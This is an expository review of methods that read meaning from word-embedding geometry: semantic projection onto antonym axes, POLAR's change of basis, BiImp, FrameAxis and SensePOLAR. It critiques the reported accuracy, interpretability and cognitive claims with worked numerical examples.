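*Semantic Projection*, the 2018 preprint of the study by Grand, Blank and colleagues, lists all the seed words, and they change how some of the correlations look. The wetness axis ran from "dry", "country" and "land" to "wet", "water" and "ocean". An axis from "land" to "ocean" would be expected to separate whales from camels, so the correlation of 0.79 for animals may show little more than that sea animals occur in texts about the sea. The weight axis ran from "light", "skinny" and "thin" to "heavy", "fat"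 and "thick", and was useless for animals, with a correlation of 0.07. Yet big animals are mostly heavy, and the size axis ordered the same animals fairly well, so the vectors contained a good guide to weight. Perhaps the weight axis missed it because "fat" and "skinny" usually describe the build of people.

Some of what the axes recovered is better described as stereotype than as knowledge. Raters agreed fairly well about which first names sound intelligent or rich, and the embedding's projections correlated with their ratings at 0.65 for intelligence and 0.53 for wealth. Both correlations were higher than the one for the intelligence of animals.

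Disagreement among the raters does not explain the failures. Across the 52 experiments, the correlation between how well projection did and how reliable the ratings were was 0.39, and for pairwise order consistency it was 0.17, too low to distinguish from zero. Grand and colleagues suggested two other explanations. Speakers may use many different words for the same smell or sound, which would leave each word with fewer contexts for a program to learn from and make its vector noisier. Other features may rarely come up in writing. Grand and colleagues did not test either explanation, though both are testable.

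### What the numbers mean for two objects

The median pairwise order consistency was 65 per cent, which means that a typical axis ranks about 65 in 100 randomly chosen pairs of objects in the same order on the feature as the raters do, compared with 50 in 100 by chance.

The correlation of 0.47 amounts to nearly the same thing. If the projections and the ratings together follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with correlation *r*, the expected share of pairs in the same order is

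1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π,

which is 66 per cent for a correlation of 0.47. To be right three times in four, an axis would need a correlation of 0.71, and to be right nine times in ten it would need 0.95. Even the gender axis for first names, at 0.94, ordered 87 per cent of pairs correctly.

Ordering animals by size gave one of the better results. The 34 animals make 561 pairs, and the axis put 74 per cent of them in the raters' order, leaving about 146 in the wrong order. This is enough to show that the embedding contains information about size, but the axis is a poor substitute for looking up a particular animal's size.

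No method could agree perfectly with the ratings, because the ratings contain noise. To estimate the highest agreement possible, the researchers split the raters in each experiment into two halves and compared their ratings. The median correlation between halves was 0.94, and the halves put 88 per cent of pairs in the same order. Adjusting for this noise raised the method's median correlation with the ratings from 0.47 to 0.52. The square of 0.52 is 0.27, so a typical axis accounted for about 27 per cent of the explainable variation in the ratings.

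The adjustment for pairwise order consistency is easier to misread. Grand and colleagues divided 65 by 88 and reported that projection reached 74 per cent of the upper bound. Random guessing, which would score 50 per cent, would reach 57 per cent of the same bound. Projection scored 15 percentage points above chance, which is about 39 per cent of the 38-point gap between chance and the raters.

The adjusted scores also depend on the choice of limit. In the preprint, Grand and colleagues used the average agreement between one rater and all the others, which gave a much lower limit, with a median correlation of 0.76. With that limit, the same raw results gave an adjusted correlation of 0.61 and an adjusted order consistency of 90 per cent. I think the later version is better because the axes had to predict the average rating of about 25 people, which is more reliable than any one person's rating.

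*What words can convey*, an announcement from MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, where part of the team worked, reported that the model had organised words very much as the volunteers had. That is a fair description of the gender results, but not of the 20 experiments that failed at least one of the two significance tests.

### One end, fewer extremes and other models

Subtracting "small" from "big" is necessary because the vector for "big" alone does not reliably point towards big things. Grand and colleagues repeated every experiment with only one end of each scale. For size, for example, they projected the animals onto the average of "large", "big" and "huge", and separately onto the average of "small", "little" and "tiny". Across the experiments, the median correlation fell to 0.06 and the median pairwise order consistency to 53 per cent.

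In the preprint, projecting onto only the end that stands for more of a feature gave a median correlation of 0.18 with the human ratings, and projecting onto only the end that stands for less gave a median of 0. In the published version, the researchers also let the one-ended method use whichever end fitted the ratings better in each experiment. It still did significantly worse than the two-ended method, despite the unfair advantage of using the answers to choose the end. Measuring each object's distance from one end, instead of projecting onto it, did worse still. So in a real embedding too, most of the method's accuracy comes from subtracting one end from the other.

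A second worry was that the results might depend on a few obvious cases. Text about whales may well include the word "huge", and text about mice the word "tiny". If the axis placed those two correctly and ordered everything between them at random, the correlation could still be fairly high. The researchers took the 32 experiments with significant results and removed the highest- and lowest-rated objects, one pair at a time, until ten were gone. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, and the median pairwise order consistency fell from 73 to 66 per cent.

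Some decline was inevitable because objects in the middle of a scale are closer together, which makes them harder for people to order as well. The raters' split-half reliability fell from 0.95 to 0.90. Grand and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this decline and the one in projection, and concluded that extreme objects help projection only as much as they help people.

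That conclusion depends on how one measures a decline. The researchers' plots used Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1, so the raters' drop from 0.95 to 0.90 is larger there than the projections' drop from 0.61 to 0.47. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation explained, which fell by about two fifths for the projections (from 0.37 to 0.22) and by a tenth for the raters (from 0.90 to 0.81). Without the easy objects, the axes still ordered 66 per cent of pairs correctly, well above chance, so they do carry information about the middle of the scale. But this figure comes only from experiments in which the projections had already worked.

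The researchers also repeated the study with word2vec and FastText, which are static embeddings like GloVe, and with ELMo and BERT, which are language models that compute a vector for a word in a particular sentence.

| Model | Median correlation | Adjusted for reliability | Median pairwise order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.52 | 65% |
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.44 | 65% |
| FastText | 0.41 | 0.44 | 64% |
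| word2vec | 0.33 | 0.35 | 62% |
| ELMo | 0.26 | 0.31 | 59% |

All five models did better than chance, so the effect is not specific to GloVe. Their ranking is harder to interpret because they were not all trained on the same text. ELMo may have done poorly because, as Grand and colleagues noticed, it gave very similar vectors to words from the same category, which makes words like "horse" and "camel" hard to distinguish.

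### Later tests

In the most direct follow-up, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same 52 sets of ratings with LLaMA3-70B, a large language model from Meta. They gave the model a few descriptions paired with the right words, then a description of, say, a cheetah, and took the vector the model computed just before producing the word. The median rank correlation with the ratings was 0.817, and 48 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. By the formula above, the median corresponds to roughly four in five pairs being in the right order.

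The comparison with GloVe is not quite like for like. Xu and colleagues ran each axis between extreme objects, such as "ant" and "whale" for size, rather than between adjectives, and the model had seen those objects as examples. Setting up such a test requires already knowing which animals are biggest and smallest. The model's advantage over the older embeddings remained when the researchers left the extreme objects out of the correlations, so these differences probably don't fully explain it. The weakest result was also different: it was now clothing by age, where GloVe had scored 0.56.

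*Context Matters* (2019), by Iordan and colleagues, had already used objects as the ends of an axis. It averaged nine differences between example objects and chose separate examples for natural things and for vehicles, so that "size" could have a different direction in each. That might help with the size axis, which worked for animals and failed for cities. The size of a city means its population, and there is no strong reason for the vectors of big and small cities to differ in the same way as those of an elephant and a mouse.

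Embeddings predict other perceptual features with mixed success. Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2025), in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, reviewed attempts to predict human ratings from embeddings and found that predictions are usually better for social and causal features than for sensory ones, with brightness and speed among the worst. Predictions of speed were also weak in the 52 experiments. In their own tests with word2vec and BERT, Carter and colleagues predicted shape ratings very well but brightness ratings only moderately well. Giving the model a helpful phrase, such as "the brightness of charcoal", instead of the word alone did not improve its predictions.

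All the ratings in the 2022 study came from people in the United States, and all the text was English or mostly English. Researchers have applied a related measure of pleasantness to embeddings in seven languages, including Chinese, Polish and Turkish. But as with SemAxis, success with pleasantness is weak evidence that other axes would work, such as one for ordering animals by size in a Turkish embedding. *A large dataset of semantic ratings and its computational extension* used embeddings to extend human ratings of Chinese words to new words. It warned that the computed ratings may be less accurate than human ones and that English and Chinese vectors do not match exactly.

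### Is the knowledge in the mental lexicon?

Grand and colleagues also concluded that the knowledge they had recovered "must be stored in the mental lexicon", a person's store of knowledge about words. Psychologists often distinguish the lexicon from semantic memory, which holds general knowledge of the world. Under that division, the lexicon might record that "elephant" names an animal, while semantic memory would hold most of what a person knows about elephants. Grand and colleagues argued that the lexicon contains much more of this detail than people had thought.

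Their argument has four steps:

1. People keep track of which words occur together.
2. These patterns of co-occurrence are therefore part of the mental lexicon.
3. The patterns contain knowledge about size, danger and other features, since projection recovers it from them.
4. If one can recover knowledge from a pattern that a person has stored, the person has in effect stored the knowledge too.

The argument does not require that anyone learned the size of elephants from language. Most people have seen elephants, or pictures of them, and may have learned it that way, in which case the lexicon would also hold the same information.

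Good evidence supports the first step, at least in a modest form. Grand and colleagues cite experiments showing that reading time depends on how predictable a word is, and that one-year-olds distinguish frequent phrases such as "clap your hands" from infrequent ones. In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, Van Paridon and Lupyan give a reason why people would need such patterns. Speakers have to agree roughly on what words mean, but many words don't refer to anything they can point at. Watching how others use a word in context is one way to reach agreement.

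However, the third step concerns patterns in 42 billion words. Suppose a person hears and reads 50,000 words a day, an invented but fairly generous figure. In 20 years that comes to 365 million words, less than a hundredth of what GloVe was trained on. A child may well learn that "clap" goes with "hands" from far less, but the differences in surrounding words that separate a horse from a camel on a size axis are much fainter. The experiments do not show that these differences would be detectable in the amount of language one person encounters. This could be tested by training an embedding on a few hundred million words of the kind people ordinarily hear and read, then repeating the 52 experiments with it.

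Semantic projection also relies on GloVe's compressed vectors, whereas a person could store many facts about which words go together without compressing them in a similar way. *A large dataset of semantic ratings and its computational extension* points out more generally that counting co-occurrences in a large body of text differs from how people learn and understand words.

I find the fourth step the weakest, because a person may be unable to reach knowledge that follows from what they have stored. Someone who has memorised a railway timetable has all the information needed to work out which station has the longest average wait. But it would be odd to say that this fact is stored in their memory if they have never worked it out and could not do so without pencil and paper.

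Grand and colleagues' reply is that very little working out is needed, since one subtraction and one projection are enough. They describe the knowledge as explicitly represented in the geometry of the embedding, though their preprint called it implicitly represented. The short procedure does count in favour of the embedding, but it is short only after the GloVe vectors have been fitted, and only for someone who already knows that "small" and "big" are the words to subtract. To extend the point to people, one would have to show that they have something like these vectors and do something like projection with them. Ratings that agree with the axes cannot show this, because the raters could have reached the same answers by remembering what elephants look like.

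It would be more telling if people made the same mistakes as the axes, but the evidence so far suggests they do not. The weight axis put animals in a nearly random order, whereas people know that an elephant weighs more than a hamster. The vectors may still contain information about weight, since Erk and Apidianaki later got better results on these ratings by fitting axes partly to human judgements. But people must either have another source for the weight of animals or make better use of the one they share with GloVe.

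A weaker claim still holds, and Grand and colleagues make it too. The experiments are a proof of principle that a learner with access only to word patterns could pick up a fair amount about the size, danger and gender associations of things. But those patterns exist because the people who wrote the web pages were writing about what they had seen.

### Evidence from people born blind

Whether people actually learn this way is a separate question, best tested on people who have never had the relevant experience. In the McGovern Institute's announcement, Fedorenko, one of the study's senior authors, described word co-occurrence as a very powerful source of learning about things a person may never have perceived. People blind from birth, for example, know a good deal about the visible world that they cannot have learned by looking.

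Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 blind people and 22 sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs are in meaning. The 2,041 pairs included verbs of sight such as "peek", verbs of light such as "shimmer", and verbs of touch, sound and movement. Blind participants agreed with each other about verbs of touch more than sighted participants did. Grand and colleagues cite this study, among others, as evidence that word patterns may be enough for learning fine distinctions such as those between "look", "see" and "glance". In their preprint, which came out before this study, they made the stronger claim that the patterns "are indeed sufficient".

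The softer wording is right. If blind people know how a glance differs from a stare, then people can acquire that knowledge without sight, but they may not have acquired it from co-occurrence. Unlike GloVe, a blind child can ask what glancing is and get an explanation, and a blind adult can reason from a story in which someone glances at a clock.

Researchers argued over this distinction in 2019, after Kim, Elli and Bedny published a study of what blind and sighted adults know about animals' appearance. The two groups agreed fairly well about animals' shape and skin texture and least well about their colour. Colour is the easiest of these to put into a word, so if blind people learned mainly from what sighted people say, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour. Kim and colleagues proposed that blind people infer appearance from other things they know. Someone who learns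 that an unfamiliar animal is a bird can conclude that it has feathers without ever hearing the animal's name used with the word "feathers".

Critics replied that programs that learn only from word associations, with no mechanism for inference, partly reproduce the judgements of both blind and sighted people. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) disagreed about colour in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. Kim and colleagues answered that language does help people learn what animals look like, but that co-occurrence statistics do not.

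Text may be a poor source for the colours of things because writers rarely mention what everyone can see. They tend to name a colour when it is surprising, just as they write "male nurse", so "black sheep" appears more often than the proportion of black sheep would suggest. Colours also have associations, such as red with hot and blue with cold, which many people blind from birth share with the sighted. In *Learning about color from language*, Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) projected word vectors and found these same associations in the statistics of language. Text can therefore convey that red is associated with heat, even if it is a poor guide to which animals are red.

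Large language models have a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues gave LLaMA3-70B sets of three objects and asked it to pick the odd one out, then compared its choices with those people had made from pictures. The model's choices matched people's 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would match 33 per cent of the time, and disagreement among people limited the achievable score to about 68 per cent. The match was worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. Xu and colleagues noted the parallel with people born blind, who differ most clearly from the sighted in what they know about colour. They suggested that language may be an inefficient way to learn such properties, or may contain no information about them at all.

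People can make up for some of what language leaves out by thinking about what things are for. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* describes an experiment in which 19 people born blind and 59 sighted adults estimated how many colours various objects have. Many colours serve a purpose for half of the objects, such as a book of fairy tales or fruit sweets, but would be pointless or distracting for the rest, such as an instruction manual or painkillers. A person who knows that fairy-tale books are meant to delight children can guess that they are colourful without having seen one or come across "colourful" beside "fairy tale".

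## Rewriting a whole vector on hundreds of scales

A completed Osgood questionnaire gave a profile of a concept, with a mark on every scale. Semantic projection produces only one score at a time, and the 300 numbers in the word's vector remain as hard to interpret as before. In 2020 Binny Mathew, Sandipan Sikdar and colleagues proposed POLAR, a method that rewrites every vector in an existing embedding as a profile on up to 1,468 scales between opposite words. A program can then use the profile instead of the original vector.

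POLAR makes its axes from pairs of opposites, as SemAxis does, and stacks them in a matrix with one row per scale. SemAxis would now take the cosine between the word and each row. POLAR instead looks for the amount of each axis that is needed to build the word's vector. If the axes are *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and the word's vector is *x*, it looks for numbers *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on such that

*p*₁*a*₁ + *p*₂*a*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*a*ₙ = *x*.

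These numbers are the word's new coordinates, and mathematicians call the operation a change of basis. It is like describing a place as three blocks along one street and two along another instead of so many metres east and north, and the streets don't have to cross at right angles.

### Why a coordinate is not a projection

When the axes are not at right angles, a word's coordinate on a scale can differ from its projection, even in sign. Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions, the size axis is (1, 0), and the weight axis is (1, 1), because heavy things tend to be big. A word with the vector (1, 2) has a projection of 1 on the size axis, but its size coordinate is −1, because (1, 2) = −1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1).

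| Scale | Axis | Dot product with the word | Coordinate of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| small–big | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| light–heavy | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |

The coordinates are correct, since −1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 2). Two units of the weight axis add two units of size, but the word has only one, so the size coordinate must be −1. The −1 therefore means that the thing is smaller than its weight would suggest, as a cannonball is. The word still projects towards "big", so it would be a mistake to read the −1 as a questionnaire rating of "small". A projection differs from a coordinate here in the same way that a simple correlation differs from a coefficient in a regression with several variables.

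Apart from a factor for each axis's length, the two readings agree only when the axes are at right angles. At most 300 axes can be at right angles to one another in 300 dimensions, so some axes in a list of 1,468 must overlap. In the embeddings of large language models, the overlaps appear to be large. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) found that words' projections on many antonym axes largely reduce to three dimensions.

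Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) extended POLAR to separate the senses of a word in *SensePOLAR*. They considered replacing the change of basis with what they call a linear transformation, presumably plain dot products with the axes. They kept the change of basis because the alternative did not preserve the structure of the original space, which already separated different senses of a word well. That is a reason to use the change-of-basis coordinates as input to another program, but it does not make them easier for a person to read.

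### Too few scales, too many, and nearly the right number

If there are as many axes as dimensions and no axis is a combination of the others, only one set of coordinates reproduces the word's vector. Otherwise POLAR uses the Moore–Penrose inverse, a rule for choosing coordinates when no set fits exactly or more than one does.

With fewer axes than dimensions, most vectors can't be written exactly as a combination of the axes, so the rule picks the closest combination. If the example had a third dimension, with axes (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and the word at (1, 2, 5), the coordinates would still be −1 and 2. They don't capture the 5, so a word at (1, 2, −5) would have the same profile.

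With more axes than dimensions, there are infinitely many exact answers, and the rule gives the one whose squared coordinates have the smallest sum. In the two-dimensional example, adding a third scale with the axis (0, 1) means that the word (1, 2) can have the coordinates (−1, 2, 0), (1, 0, 2) or (0, 1, 1), among others. Their squares add up to 5, 5 and 2, and 2 is the smallest possible sum, so the rule gives (0, 1, 1). The word's size coordinate has gone from −1 to 0 although neither the word nor the size axis has changed. A POLAR coordinate therefore depends on the whole list of scales, whereas a projection depends on only one axis.

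Scales with the same meaning also split a word's coordinate between them. If two scales both have the axis (1, 0), a word at (1, 0) gets 0.5 on each instead of 1 on a single scale. A natural way to find the scales that best describe a word is to rank them by the absolute value of their coordinates. In that ranking, a property covered by five similar scales may fall below a less important property covered by only one.

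If there are enough axes to reach every direction, the coordinate on scale *i* has a simple formula:

*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ · (*M*⁻¹*x*),

where *M* is the sum, over all the axes, of each axis multiplied by itself as a matrix. POLAR's coordinate is thus a dot product after all, but taken after *M*⁻¹ has shrunk the directions in which many axes point and stretched those in which few do. The operation resembles whitening, a transformation that removes the correlations between the directions of a space.

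The stretching becomes a problem when the axes have only small components in some direction. For example, the axes (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are almost parallel. On these axes, the word (1, 1) has the coordinates −9 and 10, while the word (1, 1.1) has −10 and 11. A change of 0.1 in the vector moves both coordinates by 1, and the large values result more from the narrow angle between the axes than from the word.

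This tends to happen when the number of axes *n* is close to the number of dimensions *d*. For axes in random directions, a standard result about large random matrices gives the largest factor by which a relative error in the vector can grow in the coordinates. It is roughly

(√*n* + √*d*) / |√*n* − √*d*|.

| Number of random axes in 300 dimensions | Largest growth of an error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 |
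| 310 | 122 |
| 500 | 7.9 |
| 1,468 | 2.7 |

A hundred random axes are well separated, and 1,468 cover every direction many times over. With about 300, some directions are covered only by the last few axes, and usually poorly. Axes made from real antonyms overlap more than random ones, so the true factors are probably higher.

### Choosing the scales

A profile of 1,468 numbers is also too long to read, so Mathew and colleagues tried three ways of shortening the list. One picked scales at random, as a baseline. Another kept the scales on which the words in the vocabulary vary most. The third looked for axes as close to perpendicular to one another as possible.

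Choosing scales with high variance is reasonable, because a reader learns nothing from a scale on which all words score about the same. But nearly parallel axes also produce coordinates that vary widely, as in the example with −9 and 10, so high variance can be a symptom of instability. Choosing axes near right angles avoids this and brings the coordinates closer to projections. However, it may favour odd pairs of words, because an axis will be close to perpendicular to the rest if it has hardly any meaning or a meaning that no other axis on the list shares.

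Engler and colleagues recommend the variance and orthogonality methods for removing redundant scales. WordNet, the dictionary database that supplied their opposites, has five scales for different senses of "wet" and "dry". They observed that adding pairs does not necessarily improve performance, and they knew of no clear way to find the best number of pairs.

### Do people choose the same scales?

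Mathew and colleagues reported that the scales POLAR selected for a word agreed with human judgement. Engler and colleagues took the same approach with their own version, which had 1,763 scales and used vectors from BERT. They chose 15 common nouns, verbs and adjectives at random and gave each a short context. For each word, they shuffled together the five scales with the largest coordinates and five random scales from the lower half of the ranking. Three people per word picked the five scales that represented it best and rated the word on each from 1 to 7. The researchers treated the five scales with the most votes as correct.

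| Top scales considered | All of them among people's five | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 55.8% | 22% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 18.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 0.4% |

People chose the method's highest-ranked scale 87.6 per cent of the time, but agreement fell quickly after that. They chose both of the top two scales 55.8 per cent of the time, so when they chose the first, they also chose the second about 64 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent by chance. For about nine words in ten, people replaced at least one of the method's five scales with a random scale from the bottom half of the ranking.

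The test is fairly easy for the method because people never saw the scales ranked in the upper half but outside the top five. With 1,763 scales, that leaves out nearly 900, some of which may have described the word better than the five shown. The test shows that people usually find scales with large coordinates more fitting than scales with small ones, but it does not show that the largest coordinates belong to the most fitting scales.

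### BiImp: assigning meanings during training

POLAR rewrites a finished embedding. An alternative is to give the dimensions meanings during training. Ordinary training does not tie any concept to a particular coordinate. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, Şenel, Utlu and Şahinuç (2018) modified GloVe to reward large values on a chosen dimension for all the words in a thesaurus group. Related words outside the group also got larger values on that dimension.

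That method left the negative half of every dimension unused. *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts* (Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues, 2022) gave the negative half its own concept, so that 300 dimensions could hold 600 concepts. The method, BiImp, was trained with word2vec on about 2.1 billion words of Wikipedia. The word group for each concept came from *Roget's Thesaurus* or WordNet, and a setting controlled how strongly training pulled each group towards its end of the dimension.

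The two ends can be opposites, such as male and female, but in the main experiments the researchers paired the groups at random, requiring only that they share no words. One end of a dimension might contain words for furniture and the other words for diseases. Zero on such a dimension is not a meaningful midpoint, and the dimension is not a semantic differential. BiImp does have an advantage over POLAR, because each score is one of the vector's own coordinates and the axes are at right angles, so the score is both a coordinate and a projection.

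Şenel and colleagues also put gender on one dimension, with male and female at opposite poles. People's stereotypes of occupations correlated more closely with this dimension than with the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". They then used the vectors to predict people's occupations from 397,907 short biographies. With ordinary word2vec, accuracy was 71.7 per cent, and the classifier identified the correct occupation at rates that differed between men and women by 9.4 percentage points on average. An existing method for removing gender bias reduced the gap to 8.7 points. Combining that method with BiImp and deleting the gender dimension reduced the gap to 6.6 points, and accuracy was 69.7 per cent.

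### Task accuracy as evidence

The argument for both methods is roughly that their vectors are interpretable and still perform about as well as the originals. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) lists tests of POLAR on classifying news articles, questions and sentiment; grouping the words in noun phrases; finding attributes that distinguish two words; completing analogies; and judging similarity. It reports that POLAR kept its performance on most of them.

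Şenel and colleagues ran an independent comparison that included a 500-scale version of POLAR built on the Wikipedia vectors used in the word2vec column below. Parsimax only rotates the vectors, and SOV turns them into longer vectors with many zeros.

| Test | word2vec | POLAR, 500 scales | Parsimax | SOV | BiImp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies of meaning | 79.9 | 70.5 | 79.6 | 52.6 | 79.7 |
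| Analogies of grammar | 67.6 | 56.1 | 67.5 | 41.6 | 66.3 |
| Word similarity | 60.7 | 54.9 | 60.7 | 56.1 | 60.3 |
| Sentiment | 80.3 | 79.1 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 80.0 |
| Question type | 85.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 84.9 |
| Computer news | 81.6 | 77.6 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 80.3 |
| Interpretability, positive end | 12.8 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 14.3 | 36.2 |
| Interpretability, negative end | 12.9 | 20.8 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 39.1 |

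POLAR lost about 6 to 11 points on the analogy and similarity tests and between 1 and 4 on the classification tests, including two on news that are not in the table. This pattern is what one would expect from the mathematics. Similarity and analogy tests use cosines, and a change of basis alters cosines unless it is a pure rotation, which explains why Parsimax scored almost the same as word2vec. A classifier can adapt. Suppose that a linear classifier makes its decisions from *u* · *x*, where *u* is a list of weights. Since *x* is the sum of the axes multiplied by their coordinates,

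*u* · *x* = *p*₁(*u* · *a*₁) + *p*₂(*u* · *a*₂) + … + *p*ₙ(*u* · *a*ₙ).

A classifier that takes the POLAR profile as input and gives scale *i* the weight *u* · *a*ᵢ makes exactly the same decisions. The small losses come from details of training, such as penalties on large weights.

If the scales cover all the original dimensions, preserved accuracy follows from the algebra and is no evidence that a person can understand the profile. Shuffling the labels, so that the good–bad scale was called wet–dry, would not change the accuracy. A linear classifier could also make the same decisions if the antonyms were replaced with random pairs such as "teacup" and "Tuesday", as long as the new axes still covered all those dimensions.

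Accuracy becomes more informative when there are fewer scales than dimensions, because the profile can then lose information the task requires. But even random directions preserve much of a vector's information, so such a test should include random word pairs for comparison. Good performance would then show that the antonyms capture what the task requires, though people might still misread the scores. Erk and Apidianaki similarly distinguish whether an axis reveals what a model has learned from whether the information helps the model in a task.

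The last two rows of the table report a more direct attempt to measure interpretability. They use the categories from *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017), which sorted more than 6,500 words into 110 of them. A dimension's score is based on the category that best accounts for the words with the most extreme values on it. If that category has ten words and four of them are among the top 50, the score is 40. SOV had the best classification results in the table but was barely more interpretable than word2vec by this measure, so better classification doesn't always come with much better interpretability.

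The measure suits BiImp better than POLAR. BiImp's training gathers groups of related words at the ends of its dimensions, which is close to what the score measures. A good scale from "dangerous" to "safe" might have tornadoes, sharks and explosives at one end and get a low score because they belong to different categories. Shuffling the scales' labels would also leave the score unchanged.

Task accuracy is a meaningful test for BiImp, unlike for POLAR, because pulling words towards chosen dimensions could damage what the vectors have learned from the text. In a version with one gender dimension and 299 others, strengthening the pull from 0.1 to 1 raised the interpretability score at the positive end from 36.9 to 54.3 but lowered accuracy on grammatical analogies from 66.6 to 45.6. Accuracy on question types hardly changed, from 84.6 to 84.2. The BiImp task results in the table are averages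 over weak settings, up to 0.2, and the interpretability scores beside them are for 0.1. BiImp's highest interpretability scores, 52.9 and 57.8, came at a strength of 1, so the claim that interpretability doesn't reduce task accuracy applies only to the weaker settings.

### FrameAxis: profiles of whole documents

*FrameAxis* (Kwak, An and colleagues, 2020) also used a long list of scales, but applied it to texts instead of single words. The aim was to detect framing, the choice to emphasise one aspect of a subject over others. For example, a newspaper can write about immigration mainly as a matter of law or mainly as a matter of work. Kwak, An and colleagues took 1,621 pairs of opposite adjectives from WordNet and scored each word on each axis by its cosine, as in SemAxis. This method involves no change of basis, so adding a scale does not change the other scores.

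Each text gets two numbers per scale. The *bias* is the average of its words' scores, weighted by how often each word occurs. The *intensity* is the average squared difference between the words' scores and the average for the whole collection of texts. A review in which half the words score 0.3 and half score −0.3 has a bias of 0, and so does a review in which every word scores 0. If the collection average is also 0, the first review has an intensity of 0.09 and the second has an intensity of 0, so intensity separates a text that uses both ends of a scale from one that uses neither. To see which results could be due to chance, Kwak and colleagues compared each set of texts with 1,000 random samples of the same size.

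In restaurant reviews, the scales with the highest intensity included hospitable–inhospitable for service and loud–soft for ambience. Averaged across the four aspects the reviews covered, bad–good ranked 1.5 out of 1,621 scales at separating positive from negative reviews, while irreligious–religious ranked about 1,299. Crowd workers saw two lists of ten scales for a group of reviews, one chosen by FrameAxis and one random, and picked the list that described the reviews better. Fifteen workers judged each of eight groups. They picked the FrameAxis list 87.5 per cent of the time when it was based on bias and 75 per cent when it was based on intensity, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Many of the errors on intensity occurred when the random list happened to include an easy general scale such as positive–negative. Because the workers judged the labels themselves, this is better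 evidence of interpretability than classification accuracy would be.

Averaging over many words also cancels some of the noise in individual scores, but it doesn't remove an error in the score of a word that occurs very often. In the GloVe vectors, "food" has a cosine of 0.43 with "savory" and 0.16 with "unsavory", so every mention of food, even in a complaint, would push a review towards "savory". Kwak and colleagues removed such topic words before calculating the scores.

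They also applied FrameAxis to 50,073 political headlines from 572 American liberal and conservative news outlets. On immigration, conservative outlets leaned further towards the "illegal" end of the illegal–legal scale than liberal ones and used the scale more intensively. The average describes the outlets' vocabulary reasonably well. But because FrameAxis ignores word order, it detects that a headline is about legality without detecting which side the writer takes. The headline closest to "illegal" announced that the United States would stop deporting some illegal immigrants, and the one closest to "legal" was a defence of Donald Trump's immigration order in the conservative *National Review*.

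### Work since POLAR

*Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021) reduced POLAR to two scales, warmth and competence, based on a theory in social psychology that people judge social groups mainly by these two traits. Single antonym pairs were not enough for such broad ideas, so the researchers averaged a set of seed words at each end of each scale. The two resulting numbers can serve as a measurement, but they cannot replace a 300-number vector as input to a program. If the two axes overlap, a group's POLAR coordinate for warmth leaves out whatever its competence already accounts for, so it may be better to report the projection as well.

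SensePOLAR carried the full list of scales over to BERT and split ambiguous pole words into their senses. More recent work on large language models has made less use of the change of basis. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses 32 axes, each the average of ten antonym differences. *POLAR* (2026) shares with the 2020 method only its name and the use of opposed word lists. It learns a vector for each user of an online platform from their posts, then tests which of two sets of phrases that vector is closer to, such as phrases about gun safety or phrases about gun rights.

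## Telling word senses apart on contextual axes

"Right" is the opposite of both "left" and "wrong", but word2vec and GloVe give it a single vector. This makes it a poor seed word for either scale. It is also a poor word to rate, because its vector is the same whichever sense the rater has in mind.

Arora and colleagues model a word's static vector as roughly the average of its sense vectors, weighted by how often each sense occurs. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) illustrates this model with the word "bank". Suppose an embedding has two numbers per word, one for correctness and one for left-to-right position. "Right" meaning correct is (4, 0), "right" as a direction is (0, 4), and the first sense is three times as common as the second. The static vector for "right" is then (3, 1). If "left" is (0, −4), the axis from "left" to the static vector for "right" is (3, 5), whereas the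 axis from "left" to the direction sense alone is (0, 8).

| Word | Vector | Score with the static "right" as the pole | Score with the direction sense as the pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | (4, 0) | 2.06 | 0 |
| starboard | (0, 2) | 1.71 | 2 |

On the static axis, "correct" is further to the right than "starboard". Engler and colleagues found a similar problem with real vectors, where the original POLAR rates "correct" highly on its left–right scale. Their method, SensePOLAR, avoids the problem by using vectors from the language model BERT.

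### A vector for each occurrence

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a starting vector that depends only on the token and its position. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, or 24 in the larger version. Each layer adds to every token's vector a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens' vectors. Google trained the model to guess hidden words in real sentences, so it learned weights that bring in information useful for guessing them. By the upper layers, the vector for "right" in "the right answer" reflects the word "answer" and differs from the vector for "right" in "the right bank of the river".

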